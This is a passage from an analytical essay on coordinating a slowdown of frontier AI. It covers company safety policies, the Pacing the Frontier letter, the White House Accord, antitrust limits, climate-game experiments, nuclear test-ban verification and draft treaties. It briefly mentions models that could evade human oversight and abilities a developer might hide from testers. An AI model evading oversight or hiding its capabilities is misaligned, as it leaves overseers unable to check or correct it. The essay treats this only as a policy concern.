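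Anthropic cited this kind of competition as its reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for everyone. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that careful developers who paused alone would also lose their ability to do safety research, though it acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

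In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with highly capable models are more careful than it is. It makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic gives up little by holding back when no competitor is close enough to overtake it. Its promise to match careful competitors is closer to the strategy that makes restraint stable in the two-company game. But the promise applies only if *all* competitors with such models are careful, so one reckless developer releases Anthropic from it even if every other developer is holding back.

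The promise also requires strong evidence that the others are careful. In the game, if a breach would be detected in three months, a company should hold when there is at least a one-in-six chance that its rival will hold. Anthropic's standard is far more demanding, and would make sense only if a breach could go unnoticed for most of the agreement or give the cheater a lasting lead.

Anthropic accepts extra duties if it decides that the industry's models pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because competitors' models pose much of that risk anyway. Its Risk Report must explain what the company knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without anyone noticing, but they don't stop it from going ahead.

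### Whether to stop alone

The usual argument against one company stopping alone is that a less careful company would take the lead. Amodei adds that a careful company near the front can get the others to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the method probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. A company willing to publish safety research to attract staff may still be unwilling to delay a product.

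Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. He notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still improve its competitors' practices, which weakens the case for staying in front.

A more general reply is that every company can make this argument. Each can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and if they all act on this belief, they all race. The argument therefore needs evidence that the company going ahead is much safer than whoever would replace it. SaferAI's scores for the companies' written frameworks provide little such evidence, with Anthropic's at 34% and OpenAI's at 33%.

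In the race model, where all teams follow the same rule, one team's withdrawal usually makes the race safer. If five fully hostile teams know one another's capabilities and one drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 61%. A company that stays in the race to make it safer must be safer than its rivals by enough to outweigh this effect.

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that outcome, without waiting for its rivals. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Stopping might persuade governments in a way that ambiguous test results have not, because the company would be giving up revenue to make its point. But if governments did nothing, the remaining companies would carry on without it. The choice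 depends mainly on how likely governments are to respond, and no leading developer has tested that by stopping for good.

### Attempts at a common limit

Since 2024 companies and their employees have tried several ways to avoid acting alone. None has produced a shared capability threshold.

| Attempt | What the participants agreed or proposed | Capability limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | To publish a framework and hold back models whose risks they can't control | Each company sets its own | Mainly the company itself |
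| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | To ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing | None | Nobody, since the signatories promise no action |
| OpenAI's response to the letter, July 2026 | To help develop those tools | None | Nobody |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | To wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | No fixed level | Nobody named |
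| White House Accord, September 2026 | To set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | None | Auditors that the companies hire |

#### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that point. They were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

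These commitments are the closest companies have come to a joint promise to stop. METR lists six of the twenty companies as having no published framework, so at most fourteen have met even that basic requirement. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, only nine contained capability thresholds. The commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, two companies can both comply while one releases a model that the other would withhold.

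#### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

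Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. Support was uneven. Early figures quoted by Mowshowitz show that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was notably absent.

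The modest request helped attract signatures, because people could support preparing to slow down without agreeing that it was time to do so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the cautious wording. He thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the end of humanity, and that readers would probably assume the milder meaning. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was necessary to get so many people to sign.

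#### OpenAI's position

OpenAI helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios. When it endorsed the letter, the company said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. It did not say what capability level or rate of progress should trigger pacing. Altman also said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, a temporary step that the company took unilaterally.

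InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that in November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure of AI capability across the industry. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. A common measure would help companies agree on a rate of progress, because without one they could not tell whether they were all slowing by the same amount. They would have to keep the test text secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. Perplexity also wouldn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so it suits a limit on the rate of progress better than a threshold for a particular danger.

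On November 30, hours after Amodei published his second essay on pacing, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry in a post signed by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the company. A proposal from the other leading developer makes a common standard more plausible, but it does not commit any competitor to one.

#### Anthropic's waiting period

Under Amodei's three-step September plan, Anthropic would adopt embedded evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. In November he added Anthropic's 14-day waiting period as an experiment. InfoQ reports that Amodei thinks even this is enough to prevent the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. The Straits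 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said the period could grow over time.

Häggström calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress takes place during the waiting periods. The total delay is then

6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months. His assumption about progress makes the estimate generous, because Anthropic can go on using its older models for research while it waits. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to require would give 360 to 540 days by the same method. Lifland's estimate of about two months for that longer period is far lower, which suggests that most of the delay would disappear in practice.

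Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic loses significant time by waiting six weeks when rivals are a few months behind. But it chose the length itself and can end the delay when it likes, so its competitors have no firm promise to match.

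#### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

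The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

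| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

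Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract. The auditors will check whether the company's controls work, but the accord doesn't set a capability level at which the company must hold a model back. In the two-company game, restraint is stable because each company learns of the other's breach. Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board, and even a thorough audit can't reassure competitors who never see it. The companies could fix this without revealing trade secrets by letting auditors tell the other signatories whether a company had kept its promises.

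### The antitrust obstacle

Even companies that trusted one another might not be legally allowed to agree on a limit. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. A joint promise to delay new models could be seen as such an agreement. Price-fixing companies face the same payoffs as the companies in the game and gain when they all hold back, but their customers pay more. Antitrust law therefore deliberately keeps them competing, whereas supporters of pacing believe that restraint by AI companies would also benefit the public.

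Companies that agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had barred its members from competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Informal approval from officials may not help either. In a 1940 case, the court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing on the grounds that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The White House Accord therefore gives companies little protection if their regular meetings lead to an agreement to slow down.

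Some other approaches are legally much safer. Companies may lobby the government together, as they could over the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, and they can usually develop technical safety standards together if these don't exclude competitors unfairly. A company can also slow down by itself, as Anthropic has. A public promise to slow down if rivals do is less clearly safe, even if no rival has agreed to it, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some public offers to stop competing as invitations to collude.

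Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Mowshowitz reports that Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, also named antitrust as one of the difficulties. Congress could exempt a narrow agreement from antitrust law, such as one limited to waiting periods and the evaluators who verify them. The Justice Department can also review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, but private parties could still sue. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, though nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI.

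An antitrust exemption should set out what companies may discuss and let officials attend the meetings and end the agreement. Otherwise the companies could use safety talks to coordinate prices or keep out new competitors. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another.

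## Agreement among states

A legislature can impose the same limit on every company in its own country, but it has little power over companies abroad. To limit those too, governments have to agree on what the limit is, how to check compliance, and how to respond to violations. They also have to give countries that are behind in AI a reason to join, because a limit near today's frontier would keep today's leaders ahead. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the capability of any state's AI models.

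### Cooperation when the danger point is unknown

Fear of a shared catastrophe might make states cooperate without much enforcement. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that this can work when countries know where the catastrophe begins and would benefit greatly from avoiding it. Each country then has its own reason to do its share, because if it fell short, it would suffer the catastrophe too.

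*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten and did not know that climate change had inspired the game. Each student had €11 to keep or to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum. The students announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge of their own, then chose once what to contribute.

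In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other versions, after everyone had contributed, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, the loss between €10 and €20, or both.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average pledge per person | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
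| Size of the loss | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much as when it was known. Sixteen of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four still had at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation.

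The prices explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players each buy 15 chips. The tenth player can save €6 by buying none, but then loses €15 and the small payments from those chips. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer (0.01 × €15), or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so each player would like the others to buy it.

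More generally, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, a player has a reason to buy an expensive chip only when

0.05 + 15 / R > 1,

which means that R must be below about 16. Cooperation could survive a range of 143 to 157, but not one of 130 to 170. In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for a dividing line of this kind and found that groups cooperated when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large. An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to the review of these experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Players contribute more when they know that a danger point exists somewhere.

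Governments know far less about the point at which AI becomes dangerous than the students knew about the danger point in their game, so fear of catastrophe alone probably won't be enough to sustain an agreement. AI is also a harder case in some ways. No student gained by causing the loss, whereas a state that pushes ahead may gain a military or commercial lead. The students could also make up for one selfish player by contributing more, but restraint by other states can't offset one state's building a dangerous system. AI is an easier case in that most frontier development takes place in two countries, which can watch each other and respond, while the students chose once and could not react. The experiments therefore show the direction of uncertainty's effect on cooperation, but not how likely an AI agreement is to fail.

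Negotiators can avoid the problem by setting their own line and a definite penalty for crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stay out. A country that refuses to join is then certain to lose some trade, whatever it believes about the ozone layer. For this to work, the parties must be able to measure the line.

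### The 150-kiloton limit

The closest precedent for a capability threshold between rival powers is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, but it did not enter into force until December 1990.

The main dispute was over measurement. Each side estimated the other's yields from earthquake sensors far away, and the same explosion produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others. The hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves better than the ground in Nevada. Seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so if the rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst who doesn't correct for it will overestimate the yield by a factor of

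10^(0.3 / 0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like a test of about 375 kilotons. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the administration's correction was too small. Exchanging geological data and the yields of past tests would have helped, but the treaty provided for this only after the two countries had ratified it.

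In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions on site. Two years later the governments signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, allowing on-site measurement of the largest tests. By the time the treaty entered into force, the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

Both governments had said that they would observe the limit from 1976, before it was ratified, and later analysis suggests that they broadly did. They had also agreed in advance that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, which is sensible for any limit that the parties can measure only roughly. But an unproven suspicion of cheating was enough to delay ratification for years, even though yield is a single physical quantity that instruments can detect from another continent.

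AI capability is much harder to measure than the yield of a nuclear explosion. The time horizons that METR reports could be off by a factor of 2.3 because of errors in estimating how long people take to do the tasks. That is about as large as the error in seismologists' estimates of yield, even though METR has direct access to many of the models it tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement also have less time than nuclear negotiators did, because those horizons have been doubling every few months.

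### What inspectors could measure in AI

Most verification proposals therefore limit computing power instead of capability. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons: frontier developers need large amounts of computation, and others can detect development on that scale. The table lists what a rival state could check.

| What a treaty could limit | How a rival could check | What it could miss |
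|---|---|---|
| New chips | Track the output of the few factories that make them | Smuggled chips |
| Data centers | Satellite images, power use and inspections | Small or hidden clusters |
| Training runs | Records and physical access to the chips | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Capability | Tests with direct access to the model | Abilities that the developer hides or the testers fail to bring out |
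| Algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |

Checking a capability limit directly would require a government to let a rival's experts test its best models, including those it uses for hacking or defense. The tests would reveal secrets, and the rival still couldn't be sure of seeing everything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that states might ideally approve each system based on an argument for its safety, but it uses limits on training computation instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to make that argument.

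Compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve, which is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a national law. A legislature can vote to lower its threshold, but a treaty's members would all have to agree to the change unless they had given some body the power to make it.

### The diplomatic record

States came closest to a shared threshold in May 2024 at the Seoul summit, where companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples of such risks included models that could help non-state actors seeking biological or chemical weapons and models that could evade human oversight. China did not sign. The ministers wanted proposals in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris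 statement contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 set no capability limit either.

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. With weeks left, governments had not done so. The Biological Weapons Convention and similar treaties still apply to weapons made with AI's help, but they don't limit the AI models themselves.

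#### The United States and China in 2026

Since then, the main talks have been between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A consultant quoted before the next round in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the governments to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

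At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

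The U.S.-China channel is like a crisis hotline, and it needs its own threshold for which incidents are serious enough for an alert. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An event like the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved only American companies, might or might not warrant an alert.

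US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually help them agree on a capability threshold, since they would need to trust each other's tests. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

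Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. He gave his speech against AI regulation to Pacific leaders the same day.

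The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends what Joe Biden and Xi said in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it limits only how governments use AI, not what the AI can do. Udinmwen (2026) also notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

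#### Chip controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. The best chip Chinese buyers can get under license is NVIDIA's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier.

Supporters can see export controls on chips as leverage, because the United States could offer China better chips in return for accepting a limit on AI. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions in much the same way, but they applied only to countries outside the treaty, so a country could escape them by joining. Nobody has publicly made China such an offer, and as long as the export controls apply regardless of what China does about safety, they give it no reason to accept a limit.

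The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected tighter controls to follow. A government that believes this will suspect that any proposed limit is meant to hold it back. US leverage is probably shrinking too. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to offer, and inspectors will have a second supply chain to track.

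### Two worked-out proposals

Researchers have gone much further than diplomats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a scenario called Plan A, which its *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

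| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades | Delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |
| Main limit | No new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a ban on research toward superintelligence | A slowdown that the United States and China regulate jointly |
| Verification | Inspectors at every sizable group of chips | Declared data centers and open research |
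| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Destruction of computing power built since the deal |

#### A halt at 10²⁴ FLOP

The draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban larger ones. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a quarter of the estimated training compute for DeepSeek-R1. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be fatal.

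A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones, and keep any group larger than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that required approval, but reaching the prohibited range would be difficult.

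Better algorithms would undo this protection. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10²² FLOP will match today's 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers most likely, it will take two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

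They judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that delay could change that. They also wrote that once models can do much of the work of AI research, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold, which suggests that this point may be near. The draft does not yet include controls on running models.

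#### A slowdown with hostages

Plan A would let AI keep advancing, but slowly and in the open. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. It also estimates that verification hardware would cost several billion dollars at first and then add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

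The penalty is unusual. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy what the other had built since the deal began, without attacking the other's territory. To make this possible, either each side would hold a switch that could destroy the other's new chips, or the two would build new data centers in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example.

This addresses a weakness in the draft treaty, which leaves large data centers in place. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours and 10²⁶ in a little over three weeks. Sanctions would take much longer to have an effect. Scher and colleagues accept that breakout could be fast and rely on other governments being willing to act. Plan A would need less deliberation in a crisis, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use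 the switch in an unrelated dispute.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no actual decision procedures. Governments could see what every data center was doing and still disagree about whether a particular model was safe enough to train. The draft treaty avoids most such disputes by using a numerical threshold, though its members would still have to agree on when to lift the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

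### The main objections

**Secret projects.** Someone will try to cheat, and 1% of the world's AI computing power is a lot in absolute terms. Kokotajlo replies that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a project with a hundredth of the leaders' computation would be roughly three years behind. This reply works for Plan A only while the open projects keep advancing, and a secret project could also copy their published methods. Under a halt, a hidden project would eventually overtake the developers who had stopped, so the draft treaty depends much more on finding every large cluster.

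Ordinary computers are another possible source of hidden computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A would leave them unregulated unless production seemed likely to roughly double. Governments might then cap sales or require designs that can't train AI.

Chip tracking and research bans would concentrate power by giving governments new ways to control people. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. Their reply will persuade mainly readers who think companies could build an aligned superintelligence soon, which the rest of their paper argues is unlikely. Plan A tries to prevent a monopoly directly by letting many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040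 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*.

If Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases, a halt of several decades could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction outweighs the lost benefits. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who thinks medical advances will require general AI, could reasonably reject that trade-off. Plan A would give up fewer of these benefits because it slows progress without stopping it.

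In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks finding a deal that both the United States and China would sign is harder than verifying one. Plan A would attract China by sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, and he expects the United States to refuse for that reason. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Even leaders who cared more about keeping control of AI than about the lead would have to decide who gives up what.

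Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to accept a halt, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel could be a first step if the two governments defined what they must report and practiced using it. Each could then compare the other's alerts with its own intelligence and learn something about the other's honesty before either gave up any training runs.
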